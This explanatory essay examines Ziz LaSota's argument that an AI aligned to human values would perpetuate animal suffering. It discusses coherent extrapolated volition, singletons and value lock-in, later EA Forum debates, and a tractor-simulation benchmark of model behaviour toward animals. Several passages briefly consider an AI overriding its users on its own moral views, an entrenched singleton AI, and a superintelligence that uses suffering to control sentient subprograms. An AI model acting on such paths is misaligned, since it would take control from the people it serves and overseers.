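# Ziz's argument that aligning AI to human values would lock in animal suffering

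## Who is Ziz, and which project was she arguing against?

Ziz LaSota, who blogged under her first name, argued that most people are indifferent to animal suffering, and that a very powerful AI built to serve human values would carry this indifference into the far future. If she was right, the people working to align AI with human values could do more harm than good, even if every technical part of their plan succeeded.

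Police and prosecutors have since linked people in her circle to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, though the charges against LaSota concern firearms and lesser offences, not the killings. Reporting on those cases made the argument from her personal blog widely known.

### From donor to opponent

Ziz cared about animals before she had heard of AI risk. She was already a vegan when Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing human and animal suffering, introduced her to LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded that forum, and the rationalist community grew up around it. Most of what follows comes from *Net Negative*, an essay on her blog Sinceriously. She warns that her memories are old and that she guessed at the order of some events. She writes that when she learned machines might one day overtake human intelligence, her main concern was how to make that good for all sentient life,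 not just people.

In 2012 she began giving money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of AI alignment work. By then she had decided to "side with" what she called team human, and against negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most or is all that matters. The same year she asked Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whether she should retrain as a researcher or "earn to give" by taking well-paid work and donating the income. Salamon suggested that she instead go to graduate school, find a co-founder there, drop out and fund the cause through startups. Ziz went to graduate school but found no co-founder. She attended a CFAR workshop, heard Yudkowsky lecture in 2014, and by 2015 was applying to startups so she could move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

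In 2016 CFAR accepted her for its Workshop on AI Safety Strategy. Lecturers there mentioned that most newcomers to the field would probably be "net negative", meaning they would do more harm than good. The title of her essay primarily expresses her fear of being one of them, rather than a judgment on AI safety.

The break came between that workshop and 2019, though no single date marks it. During that time, CFAR staff raised concerns about her beliefs and behaviour, and CFAR stopped inviting her to its events. By 2019 she publicly opposed both organisations. She and her associates accused them of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare, so the argument about AI was one of several grievances.

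That year she and some friends staged a protest at a CFAR alumni reunion in Occidental, California. Someone who was on the way to the reunion described it in the LessWrong discussion *my journey to the dark side*. The protesters arrived early in robes and chained a vehicle across the entrance road while a class of fifth graders was still at the venue. Staff called the police, who treated the scene as a possible school shooting and searched for bombs. About a hundred people got an email telling them to stay away. Police arrested Ziz and three others.

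### What MIRI and CFAR were trying to do

MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, did theoretical research on how to give a machine much smarter than people goals that would stay good for people. The older name for such a machine is "friendly AI". CFAR began as a MIRI spin-off and ran workshops on reasoning, partly in the hope that clearer thinkers would make better progress on this confusing problem. It made that connection explicit in a late 2016 post, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR wanted to serve, among others, students choosing careers who were part of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. Ziz had been almost exactly such a student four years earlier.

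"Aligning AI to human values" combined three problems that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had treated separately. One is building a machine that can rewrite its own code and still keep a well-specified goal, which Yudkowsky thought relatively straightforward in theory. Another, which he called "the hard part", is framing the goal so that the machine doesn't wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The third is choosing something good for the machine to do, which he ranked about midway between the other two in difficulty. Ziz's argument is about that choice. She grants that the engineering works and asks who benefits.

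Yudkowsky thought choosing a goal for the AI was necessary but also a trap, because people enjoy arguing about morality more than they enjoy mathematics. On one mailing list, he announced a fee for speculating about what his proposed AI would decide. People had to donate to the institute first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass, though they could point out actual flaws for free. Discouraging this speculation is understandable if the alternative is extinction, but it was awkward for a donor whose main question was what the AI would decide about everyone who isn't human.

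### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a goal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. MIRI never had a design for CEV that anyone could have programmed. CEV specifies a goal, and three choices make up most of that specification.

The first is whose wishes count. In the 2004 essay, they are the wishes of the billions of human beings alive when the AI starts. Animals get no vote, but the extrapolated majority may later decide to give them one, and Yudkowsky mentions chimpanzees as an example. His later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three reasons not to include all mammals. One is that if people would come to care about mammals after enough thought, the procedure will already reflect that, and if they would not, including mammals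 from the start could lock in an error. Another is that extrapolated animals might want very strange things, and caring about an animal's welfare doesn't require letting it steer the future. The last is that living humans can object to the project or withdraw their support, and they might all agree to count "everyone alive", whereas animals are not party to any such agreement.

A vegan is likely to find that last reason the hardest to accept, because it treats a lack of power as grounds for exclusion. Yudkowsky also applies it inconsistently. He includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't bargain, because leaving them out would be the act of "a jerk".

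The AI then idealises people's wishes by modelling what each person would want under four changes. The 2004 essay illustrates these changes with a man named Fred.

- **Knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.
- **Thought faster.** Given another week of thought, Fred would see a better way to get what he is after, and would prefer it.
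- **Were more the people they wished they were.** Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The AI goes by the Fred who has outgrown it.
- **Had grown up farther together.** The AI models people arguing with and influencing one another, not each one thinking alone in a cell.

The extrapolation is supposed to allow for moral change. Yudkowsky wanted it to run far enough that people would look back on some ordinary practice of today as a crime, as they now do with slavery. His list of candidates includes "keeping chimpanzees in cages".

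The AI then has to combine billions of idealised wishes, and it acts only where they cohere. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. On Arbital he applies this to animals, arguing that few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to stop it. In his view, a vegan therefore has no need to seize control of the process.

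This is the most direct reply to Ziz in the literature on CEV, and it depends on a rule for weighing votes that Yudkowsky never settled. In the 2004 essay, he demoted the rules about strength and consensus to features that a good future might have but that the AI's starting procedure may not include. The Arbital version relies on a "parliament" in which each party can use its influence on the issues it cares about most. In 2023 he added a concession to a critic, Thomas Cederborg, about one form of that parliament, in which a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and no future is worth 0, failed negotiations are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. That is slightly worse than no future at all, so the 1% can demand nearly anything.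 Giving weight to minorities with intense preferences would therefore protect animals only if those minorities were kind.

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose is to work out what procedure humanity would prefer and then replace itself with that one. In the meantime, he expected it to give humanity something like emergency first aid. Where people's wishes don't cohere, it leaves the options open, and if they cohere nowhere, it shuts down. Before the AI's final start, the programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. At the 2016 workshop, Ziz cited the Last Judge from the CEV paper when she asked people she trusted to judge whether she would do more harm than good.

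Yudkowsky also saw that the procedure could go wrong for reasons much like hers. If only 20% of people were nice, even after extrapolation, the other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to forbid it in advance, because he thought programmers who write their own morality into the AI have taken over the world. The later account adds a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote is no, the AI runs the process again without the parts of people that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if given unchecked power. If the second vote is also no, the AI shuts down. The account doesn't specify whether "others" includes pigs, which is most of what matters for Ziz's argument.

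### Why the choice would be hard to undo

Ordinary political mistakes slowly get corrected, but Ziz's worry assumes a world in which they don't. She uses the term "singleton" for such a world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent AI could be one, but so could a democratic world republic, and a singleton may contain a great deal of variety. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

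Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, such as an end to arms races. The main drawback is that nothing outside a bad singleton can correct it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, or its reformers copy a neighbour. None of this can happen when there is only one agency at the top. Bostrom thought a singleton with good enough surveillance might be "perpetually stable".

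Lock-in is the fixing of one set of values for a very long time, so that later moral change cannot correct it. The survey post *what is lock in* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, argues that past empires failed to last forever and values kept drifting because rulers died and could not choose what their successors would believe. A dominant power with advanced AI could train a system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the army and the police, and store copies in several places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Forethought also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without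 their elders' commitments. If so, designing one's successors would remove a cause of progress as well as a source of instability. The essay claims only that such events are likely enough to matter.

Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid lock-in. He asked what the ancient Greeks could have told a superintelligence that would not have condemned their descendants to an eternity of glorious deaths in battle, and his answer was a procedure for changing one's mind. But CEV still starts from the people alive on one day and from one method of idealising them, and the whole future follows from what those people, once idealised, turn out to care about.

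Nobody has built an AI that follows CEV. Yudkowsky came to think it was far too hard for a first attempt, and recommended on Arbital that the first very powerful AI carry out some limited task instead. The leading laboratories now train their models on human feedback and written principles. People compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. The companies write the principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, and revise them from time to time.

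## What did Ziz write about AI and animals?

The best evidence for Ziz's views on AI and animals is a few paragraphs in *Net Negative* and some replies she posted under it. The essay is mostly about her attempt to find out, at CFAR's 2016 workshop, whether she was a danger to the world. Animals come up when she explains her values to people there.

The archived copy is undated. Ziz must have finished it after CFAR's 2017 alumni reunion, because she mentions having permission to discuss the events, which a commenter says she received there. In *The Zizians*, Mojave dates her posts accusing MIRI and CFAR of wrongdoing to shortly before the 2019 protest, so 2019 is the most likely year. Mojave is hostile to Ziz and wrote to warn people against joining her. Some of Ziz's comments are later. In one, she complains about what "some smear site", presumably Mojave's, had published a year earlier.

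The workshop's rules let participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so she calls the others Person A (a senior figure there), Person B (a colleague or follower of A) and Person C (another participant). Her memory is the only record of these conversations. In the LessWrong discussion *my journey to the dark side*, someone she had quoted on another occasion denied saying it and complained that most of her "quotes" distort in the same way. This person had also forgotten the details of the talk, which was more than three years old. The dispute is a reason to be careful with the replies she reports, but less so with her own opinions, though in 2019 she may have made her 2016 views sound neater than they were.

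### Indifferent builders

Ziz told Person B about her early concern that the singularity, when machines overtake human intelligence, should benefit all sentient life. She called meat-eaters "flesh-eating monsters" who had made Earth a hell for far more people than they had ever helped.

"People" here includes animals. Ziz even uses the word for four ants that she killed in a bathtub before work, though she didn't know whether ants feel anything. She had reasoned that turning up late or unwashed would do the world more harm in the long run than killing them. The story therefore doesn't show that she gives insects about the same moral worth as human beings, though Mojave cites it as proof of that.

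Ziz's central claim is that she did not trust "most humans' indifference to build a net positive cosmos", even if technology left nobody a practical reason to eat animals. A reader in *my journey to the dark side* wondered why she thought the "flesh-eating monster hell" would survive a human-aligned AI, when almost anyone would choose meat without suffering if they could get it. Ziz had already allowed for that. She worried that if the people building the cosmos didn't care about a class of beings, they wouldn't arrange it for those beings' good, whatever they ate. She doesn't describe what the suffering would then consist of, which leaves a large gap in her argument.

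She drew her evidence from the people around her. When she compared animals to babies, some rationalists answered that it was fine to eat human babies too, as long as they weren't someone else's property. Person C said it hurt to be thought of as a flesh-eating monster. Person A thought C might go vegan, but Ziz predicted that C would keep eating meat. A had given up vegetarianism and said they had much more energy as a result, which mattered more than their diet because astronomical numbers of future lives were at stake. Ziz admits that her own morality, as far as she could put it into words, agreed with A, so even by her own standards eating meat didn't prove indifference.

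She also found it "scary" that Yudkowsky seemed to use "sentient" to mean "sapient", or able to reason like a person, rather than able to feel. If she was right, his worry that a selfish majority might vote to allow the torture of "innocent sentient beings" didn't extend to pigs. And she feared that if she came to see the rationalists as her group, their values might influence hers, and nobody would be left to judge futures on behalf of sentient beings in general.

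Ziz thought moral progress was "completely predictable" and that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, had foreseen most of it two centuries ago, including concern for animals. She did not share his view that only pleasure and pain matter. She later explained that he got so far ahead simply because he was trying, and that his theory didn't need to be especially accurate. This matters for CEV, which relies on people improving as they learn more and think longer. If anyone who tried could have found the answer by 1800, most people's failure to reach it since suggests a lack of interest more than a lack of knowledge. Ziz doesn't draw this inference herself, but her argument depends on something like it.

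### Why she sided with humanity

Given these beliefs, Ziz considered whether it would be better for the world to end first. She assumed that she could never align the singleton with the good of sentient life. As she saw it, she could side with the negative utilitarians and destroy the world before it became hell for nearly everyone, or side with the flesh-eating monsters and save it. She chose to save it. She had made this choice by 2012, and retold it at the workshop in 2016.

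She gives little justification. She says that she wasn't a negative utilitarian, and that Brian Tomasik's values frightened her because he "didn't care about good things". She resolved to decide the matter herself, however unqualified she was, then made some rough estimates and found the comparisons "not at all close". She doesn't give the estimates, so it's unclear whether she expected a human future to be good on balance or was betting on her own chance of improving it. She does say that a wheel to "partially steer the world" was available and that she would not leave it unmanned, which suggests the latter.

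Ziz acknowledged the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each take a drastic step alone, whoever most overrates the step will take it, so it happens too often. But she said it didn't really apply if nobody else had her information and values. Either A or B (she forgets which) objected that her values might be the mistake, and that if destroying the world takes fewer people than saving it, someone with the wrong values will eventually do it. Ziz said that if her values really favoured ending the world "before humans build hell across the stars", that would be good, and she had better work that out and act on it. But she had already decided to try to save the world.

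Her later words and actions fit that decision. She told Person A that Tomasik was probably "net positive", because his main effect was likely to be telling negative utilitarians not to destroy the world. In 2017, according to *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, a recollection by an associate who shared a sailboat with her, they planned a small fleet as cheap housing for people working on AI safety and in effective altruism. She is unlikely to have planned this if she thought the success of AI safety would be a catastrophe.

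Person A also asked Ziz what she would want for herself after the singularity. Ziz imagined an endless meadow of clover under the stars, where she could walk without worrying about stepping on insects and mourn what she had seen on "ancient Earth". She wanted to know how many animals she had killed before she became a vegan and, if possible, who they were. She didn't expect to live to see this best case, which included a friendly superintelligence.

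### The planet with other values

Ziz comes closest to arguing against CEV in a thought experiment. Person A had been urging her to let other people adjust her values somewhat. A linked this to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory that an agent should choose as if deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. Choosing this way can let people cooperate without a formal bargain.

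Ziz asked A to imagine waking up in another universe, where some arbitrary alien property has the role that sentience has in our moral thinking. The CEV of that planet would wipe out sentient beings and use everything to run computations that aren't people. By chance, A has the alien property and would survive, as would A's colleagues at "alt-MIRI", who know all this and don't care.

A can't object out of self-interest, because A is safe. A also can't hope to win the colleagues over by informing them, because they already know. A's position is roughly that of a vegan among people designing an AI for humanity.

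A replied that they would really start to value the alien property somewhat, in return for other people starting to value what A valued. Ziz doesn't record an answer. Elsewhere in *Net Negative* she rejects this kind of trade, and says turning against parts of her own mind for its sake would be "conspiring with a foreign power".

A's answer has some merit, because even a small share of a universe is a lot of room. A compromise that won sentient beings that share would help them more than a refusal on principle that won them nothing. But it's unclear why the colleagues would agree, since they would gain little from one more convert and the beings about to die have nothing to trade. The deal also changes what A wants, so A, the only person who objected, would object less afterwards.

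The thought experiment shows that an AI can follow a population's considered values perfectly and still do something monstrous by an outsider's standards. Ziz stipulates that outcome, so the example can't establish that humanity's CEV would lead to a similar one.

### Good and nongood

In the conversations she recalls from 2016, Ziz mostly talks about indifference. Her vocabulary of good and nongood minds came later. It appears in *Net Negative* in an aside calling Yudkowsky "single good" and in a comment about "double goods", but she defines neither term there.

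Mojave explains the theory as follows. Each person has two "cores", one for each hemisphere of the brain, each with its own values. A nongood core acts with full force only to protect itself or its offspring. In a good core, this restriction has broken down, so the core can act on behalf of others too. Someone with one good core is "single good", and someone with two is "double good". Only double good people are capable of full altruism, and nobody's cores can change. Neuroscience does not support this theory.

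The often-repeated figure that 95% of minds are nongood also comes from Mojave, who adds that about 5% of people are single good and 0.25% are double good. Ziz gives no percentages in *Net Negative*, and Mojave's are inconsistent. If 5% of cores are good and a person's two cores are independent, as Mojave thinks Ziz believed, then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of people are double good, as stated, but 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% are single good, and only about 90% have no good core. Mojave seems to have confused the percentage of cores with the percentage of people. The 95% figure is best treated as a critic's rough interpretation.

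If true, the theory would make her case against CEV much stronger. Idealising people would improve their knowledge and reasoning but leave their cores unchanged, so the AI would serve very well-informed people who still didn't care. The theory also accompanied a change in how she saw herself. In 2016 she asked others to judge whether she was fit to influence the future. In a later comment she claimed "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world", arguing that nobody else involved with AI risk even claimed to be purely good.

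### The argument in steps

The pamphlet that the protesters meant to hand out in 2019, which Mojave quotes, comes closest to stating the whole thesis. Written as notes, it asks why extinction and utopia should be the only two futures, and what would really prevent an "evil/unjust singleton". It rejects the claim that nobody would have a motive for predation after scarcity, and adds that "indifference is not enough". It also rejects the comforting thought that good people would destroy any hell, which assumes that good people will be in a position to do so.

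The pamphlet also contains a threat that good will "punish all those who would build" hell. Mojave takes this to mean people who work towards the singularity without being vegan. Mojave also alleges that Ziz supports "Nuremberg Trials" for meat-eaters, but concedes that Ziz doesn't write about this publicly. Mojave presents the pamphlet as evidence of what other members of the group believed, so it's uncertain which lines are Ziz's.

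Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Beings that can feel count morally, and we should judge futures by what happens to all of them. (Stated. That insects count about as much as humans is Mojave's addition.)
2. Most people are indifferent to what happens to animals. (Stated.)
3. Indifferent people can't be trusted to build a universe that is good on balance, even when they have no practical reason to eat animals. (Stated.)
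4. More knowledge and reflection would not make them care. (Implied by her remarks on Bentham and by the alien colleagues. The stronger claim that cores never change comes from Mojave.)
5. An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes would inherit their indifference. (Implied by the thought experiment. Mojave says only that human values "might" endorse terrible conditions for other animals.)
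6. A singleton would make the result permanent. (Implied. She treats the singleton as deciding the fate of the universe, but doesn't discuss lock-in.)
7. So an AI aligned to human values could bring about suffering on a cosmic scale. (Implied. She states the fear of humans building hell, without tying it to alignment.)
8. So work on aligning AI to human values does more harm than good. (Supplied by others.)

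The last step doesn't follow from the first seven. Whether work is net negative depends on what would happen without it, which those steps don't cover. If the alternative is extinction, Ziz had compared the two and favored saving the world. If the alternative is an AI that serves all sentient beings, the argument supports giving the AI a different goal, and much of the technical work would still be needed.

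*Net Negative* does not contain the full thesis. Mojave, who was collecting Ziz's most alarming views, quotes no other post that does, and had to paraphrase the claim about human values. In that paraphrase, Mojave calls the standard Ziz judged by "Bentham-utilitarian", but Ziz replied that she was not a Benthamite and had never thought value was only a matter of pleasure.

### Whose verdict was "net negative"?

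In the essay, Person A judges Ziz to be net negative, rather than Ziz judging MIRI that way. Ziz had described a legally doubtful startup idea for raising money, and Person A told her it could make AI alignment lose the legitimacy it needed. Ziz then asked whether Person A expected her to be net negative, and Person A said yes.

If at least two of three people she considered qualified agreed, Ziz would leave effective altruism and the rationalist community for good, and avoid any influence on the singleton. In return, she asked the judges to spend at least a full day evaluating her. A later explained that she would most likely do slightly more good than harm, but that this was outweighed by a small chance of something very bad, such as a big public drama that hurt the rationalist community. By the end of the week, A thought she would probably not be net negative if she took a long course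 in "circling", a group exercise in sharing feelings. These discussions were not about what AI would do to animals.

In the comments, Ziz writes that she no longer funds MIRI and CFAR or considers them "positive". Her reasons include discrimination against trans people, the way Person A had used their influence over her, and allegations of misconduct, which remain unproven. She doesn't cite the danger of giving an AI human values. When a reader asked whether the essay was a list of reasons not to fund such groups, she replied that she was still organising her life around saving the world and believed "very similar things about FAI [friendly AI] as I learned from them".

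## Would an AI aligned to human values lock in animal suffering?

Ziz never wrote out the full argument, but people who don't share her theory of good and nongood minds have since made most of it. In March 2026 the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, held a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any mental work as well as people can. Votes in the thread, *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), were spread across the whole range from agreement to disagreement, and one participant observed that a slight majority disagreed.

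### Would people care about animals after enough thought?

Yudkowsky made the hopeful case on Arbital, arguing that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. For example, a superintelligent AI could presumably make the bacon people want without using a pig.

When someone asked MIRI about this on the EA Forum, a staff member was fairly sure that everyone there valued all sentient life, including animals and sentient machines. Yudkowsky thought that relatively few animal species have subjective experience, and some of his colleagues thought more do, but they saw this as a factual question on which they would change their minds. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Ziz mostly disagree about what pigs experience, and CEV should resolve that, since it is based on what people would want if they "knew more".

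This argument works best for harm that people cause as a by-product of something else they want. Wild animals are a harder case, because many people value wild nature for its own sake. If they value it only because they underestimate how much animals suffer there, better information would change their minds. If they would still want it after learning the facts, CEV would preserve it.

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, thinks we shouldn't rely on the hope that people would come to care about animals if they had enough time to think. He imagines a "men-CEV" that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Given enough time to think, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, but we couldn't be sure of it, so we would still reject the procedure if we could include everyone. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals,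 since people care most about those who are close and similar to them, and have already caused animals immense suffering for the small benefit of taste.

He also reports AI researcher Stuart Russell's objection that an AI built to care about animals directly would care about them more than humans do, which is hard to justify to humans. But an AI built to care about women directly might also care about them more than men do, and nobody would object to that.

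I think the analogy shows that exclusion is risky. The historical record is weaker evidence, because it shows how people behave at current prices and with current knowledge. Someone who buys factory-farmed chicken because it's cheap looks the same in the record as someone who would buy it at any price. Erich Grunewald, a participant in the debate, argued that attitudes to animals have improved, but that technology has outweighed the improvement by making meat much cheaper to produce.

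An AI's intelligence alone may not do much to prevent this lock-in. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 newsletter from an animal advocacy group, points to the many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion but give animals almost no weight. It compares them to equally intelligent people who once endorsed slavery or thought babies felt no pain. These comparisons also give some reason for hope, since most people eventually gave up both beliefs.

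People may also reject an AI's account of what they would value if they were better informed. If an AI told a devout believer that a better-informed version of them would lose their faith, they might well give up the AI instead, and someone attached to the idea of happy cows in a pasture could do the same. An AI that obeys its customers faces this problem, but CEV avoids it by modelling the better-informed person without asking the actual one.

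This difference explains much of the disagreement between two published estimates. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Michael Dickens (2026) recalls being reasonably confident a decade ago that CEV would include concern for all sentient beings. He still gives a deep solution such as CEV an 80% chance of being good for animals, but gives today's techniques only 50%. He thinks there is a 30% chance that people have time to find a deep solution and a 15% chance that today's techniques turn out to work, so his overall estimate of a good outcome for animals, if either happens, is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 70%.

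Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30% in the same month. He expects a successful AI to have roughly the values of an average person today, which permit factory farming. Both writers stress how uncertain they are, and neither number should carry much weight.

### Giving animals a vote

Moret proposes instead that the AI extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, which he calls Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would idealise the wishes of animals and digital beings as it does those of humans, and would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Nobody knows what an idealised squirrel would want, but Moret doesn't think that justifies leaving squirrels out, since humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either.

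Moret would have the AI serve only the beings that exist at the time, and add new ones as they come into existence. If the AI instead tried to satisfy everyone it expected to exist after its next action, it could do so easily by creating vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes. Under Moret's rule, if people chose to fill another planet with wildlife, the AI would count the new animals' wishes as soon as they existed. Because the animals would strongly oppose their own suffering, the AI would intervene. Moret thinks this would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause astronomical suffering.

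The rule lets current voters create future ones. Moret expects idealised minds to know better than to hand control to a crowd of worthless but easily satisfied beings. I'm less sure, because a faction that understood the rule would know it could gain power by creating allies.

A bigger problem is the number of small animals. Earth has around 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each human. If each ant counts as much as a human, human welfare barely affects the total. Giving bigger brains more weight doesn't necessarily solve this. A human has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant 10⁸, so if moral weight grows with the logarithm of that number, a human gets 14 units and an ant gets 8. Ants still outweigh humans by more than a million to one. The resources that support one person could support millions of ants, so an AI that maximised total welfare would have a reason to replace people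 with ants, and then ants with something even smaller.

Designers could prevent this by weighting each animal by the resources it needs, but the only justification for that rule is that it gives a tolerable answer. The AI would also have to stop wolves from hunting and feed them artificial meat, because prey animals object to being food. Without predators, hunger or disease, populations would grow rapidly unless the AI managed birth control for almost every species. Critics who follow this reasoning conclude that animals should count only through the people who care about them, which is roughly what CEV already does.

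This seems to me a good argument against maximising total welfare with a fixed weight for every nervous system, but a much weaker one against giving animals any direct protection. For example, a rule against creating new populations that suffer wouldn't require anyone to manage ants. Nobody knows what the right weights are. Anima International cites research that puts a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering at 0.005 to 1.031 times a human's, and a shrimp's at 0 to 1.149 times.

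Eckerström Liedholm opposes giving an AI a strong utilitarian commitment to animals as a final goal because of the danger, although he also fears an AI that ignores animals. Moret says there are strong reasons for his proposal, but that other considerations might outweigh them in practice.

### What would the suffering consist of?

Ziz didn't specify which animal suffering would be locked in, but factory farming is the obvious candidate, and it might continue. Advanced AI could make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, extremely cheap, but the same automation would make ordinary meat cheap too. When both cost almost nothing, people will buy whichever they prefer, and many are suspicious of food that seems unnatural. If cultivated meat has an 80% chance of becoming possible and then a 40% chance of replacing most animal meat, the chance that it ends factory farming is only 32%. If the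 second figure is 70%, the chance is 56%. A very rich society could also afford to treat farm animals far better, though it might not choose to.

The main objection is that, in this scenario, a superintelligent AI transforms the food industry but leaves the rest of society recognisable. A company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat, rather than build a colony for people who do. If most future minds are digital, farms may be a tiny part of the economy. For the distant future, I find this objection more convincing than the argument that factory farms will spread through space.

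But a strange future could still contain a great deal of suffering. Moret gives several ways it could happen:

- People might spread wildlife to other planets because they like nature, or do it accidentally by sending microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft.
- A superintelligent AI might run huge numbers of internal programs that can feel, and use suffering to control them, much as evolution used it to guide animals.
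- Researchers might simulate evolution or human history in enough detail that the simulated animals and people suffer. Others might create such simulations for entertainment.

He adds that digital minds are easy to copy, wild populations sustain themselves, and it's often hard to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering. In most of these cases, indifference is enough to allow the suffering, so they fit Ziz's worry better than factory farms do.

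Eckerström Liedholm points out that people could seed a very large number of planets with life, whereas they can't reduce the number of animals on Earth below zero. Whether seeding planets would be bad on balance depends on whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not, but he is very uncertain.

Lock-in also requires that later generations be unable to stop the harm. Dickens argues that an aligned superintelligence must either have locked-in values or be "corrigible", meaning that it obeys the people in charge and lets them change its goals. Corrigibility would allow moral progress only if those people wanted it. Eckerström Liedholm, who considers lock-in plausible but not certain, thinks people with more wealth and leisure might extend their concern to animals if their values could keep changing.

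### Worse than what?

Even if all this is right, alignment work is net negative only if the aligned future is worse than the one it replaces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned future contains benefits worth 100 and has a probability *p* of also containing suffering worth −300. Its expected value is 100 − 300*p*. If the alternative is an empty universe worth 0, alignment is worse when *p* is above 1/3. If the alternative is an unaligned future that contains some suffering and is worth −50, alignment is worse only when *p* is above 1/2.

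| Probability of vast suffering (*p*) | Value of aligned future | Compared with an empty future (0) | Compared with an unaligned future (−50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 better | 90 better |
| 0.4 | −20 | 20 worse | 30 better |
| 0.6 | −80 | 80 worse | 30 worse |

At *p* = 0.4, two people who agree about human nature, animals and the chance of disaster could still disagree about whether to support alignment if they expect different things from an unaligned AI.

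A strict negative utilitarian would set the benefit of 100 to zero. Alignment would then be worse than an empty future for any *p* above zero, and worse than the unaligned future worth −50 for any *p* above 1/6. Ziz rejected negative utilitarianism, so she can't set the benefit to zero on those grounds.

Subtracting Eckerström Liedholm's 30% from 100% doesn't give *p* either. The remaining 70% includes futures in which animals are about as badly off as they are now, while the −300 represents a far worse future.

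It is also unclear what an unaligned AI would do to animals. Jim Buhler argued that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably end animal farming, so a later end to farming can't be counted as a benefit of AI safety. That gives some support to the case against alignment, at least for farmed animals. But Buhler thinks the considerations on both sides are too uncertain to conclude that AI safety is good or bad for animals overall. An unaligned AI might also run sentient programs or simulations for its own purposes, so the alternative to alignment is not necessarily an empty future.

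Different kinds of alignment work may have different values of *p*. Dickens thinks that methods which teach an AI to respect the preferences of others in general are more likely to work, and more likely to be good for animals, than methods that make it do what users immediately want. On this view, the future is more likely to be good for everyone or bad for everyone than good only for humans. He fears a future that is good only for humans mainly if today's techniques unexpectedly succeed.

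### What current models do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among many values to weigh. Dickens guesses that an AI trained this way would not ban factory farming against its users' wishes. He also doubts that it should, because an AI willing to take drastic action on its own moral views could be catastrophic if those views were slightly wrong. Eckerström Liedholm has the impression that animal welfare isn't a high priority at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He cites a review that found only two of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents mentioned animal welfare, though the review came before the current constitution.

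Tests of behaviour give more direct evidence. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, using no extra fuel, or swerve, usually using two units from a tank of about 200. The instructions said that the crew's score depended partly on its morality, but didn't define morality or mention animals as part of it.

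GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. Five of the six models that reasoned before answering killed fewer than 6%. When the researchers removed the lines about morality, all six killed more than 84%. The effect of those lines was also easy to weaken, since adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 4% to 39%.

Both sides can use this result. The word "morality" was enough to make most of the reasoning models spare animals, which suggests the idea of morality they learned from human writing already covers pigs and opossums. Without that word, they behaved as if animals didn't matter. CEV is supposed to capture people's considered morality, whereas training a model to please its users may capture something closer to their habits.

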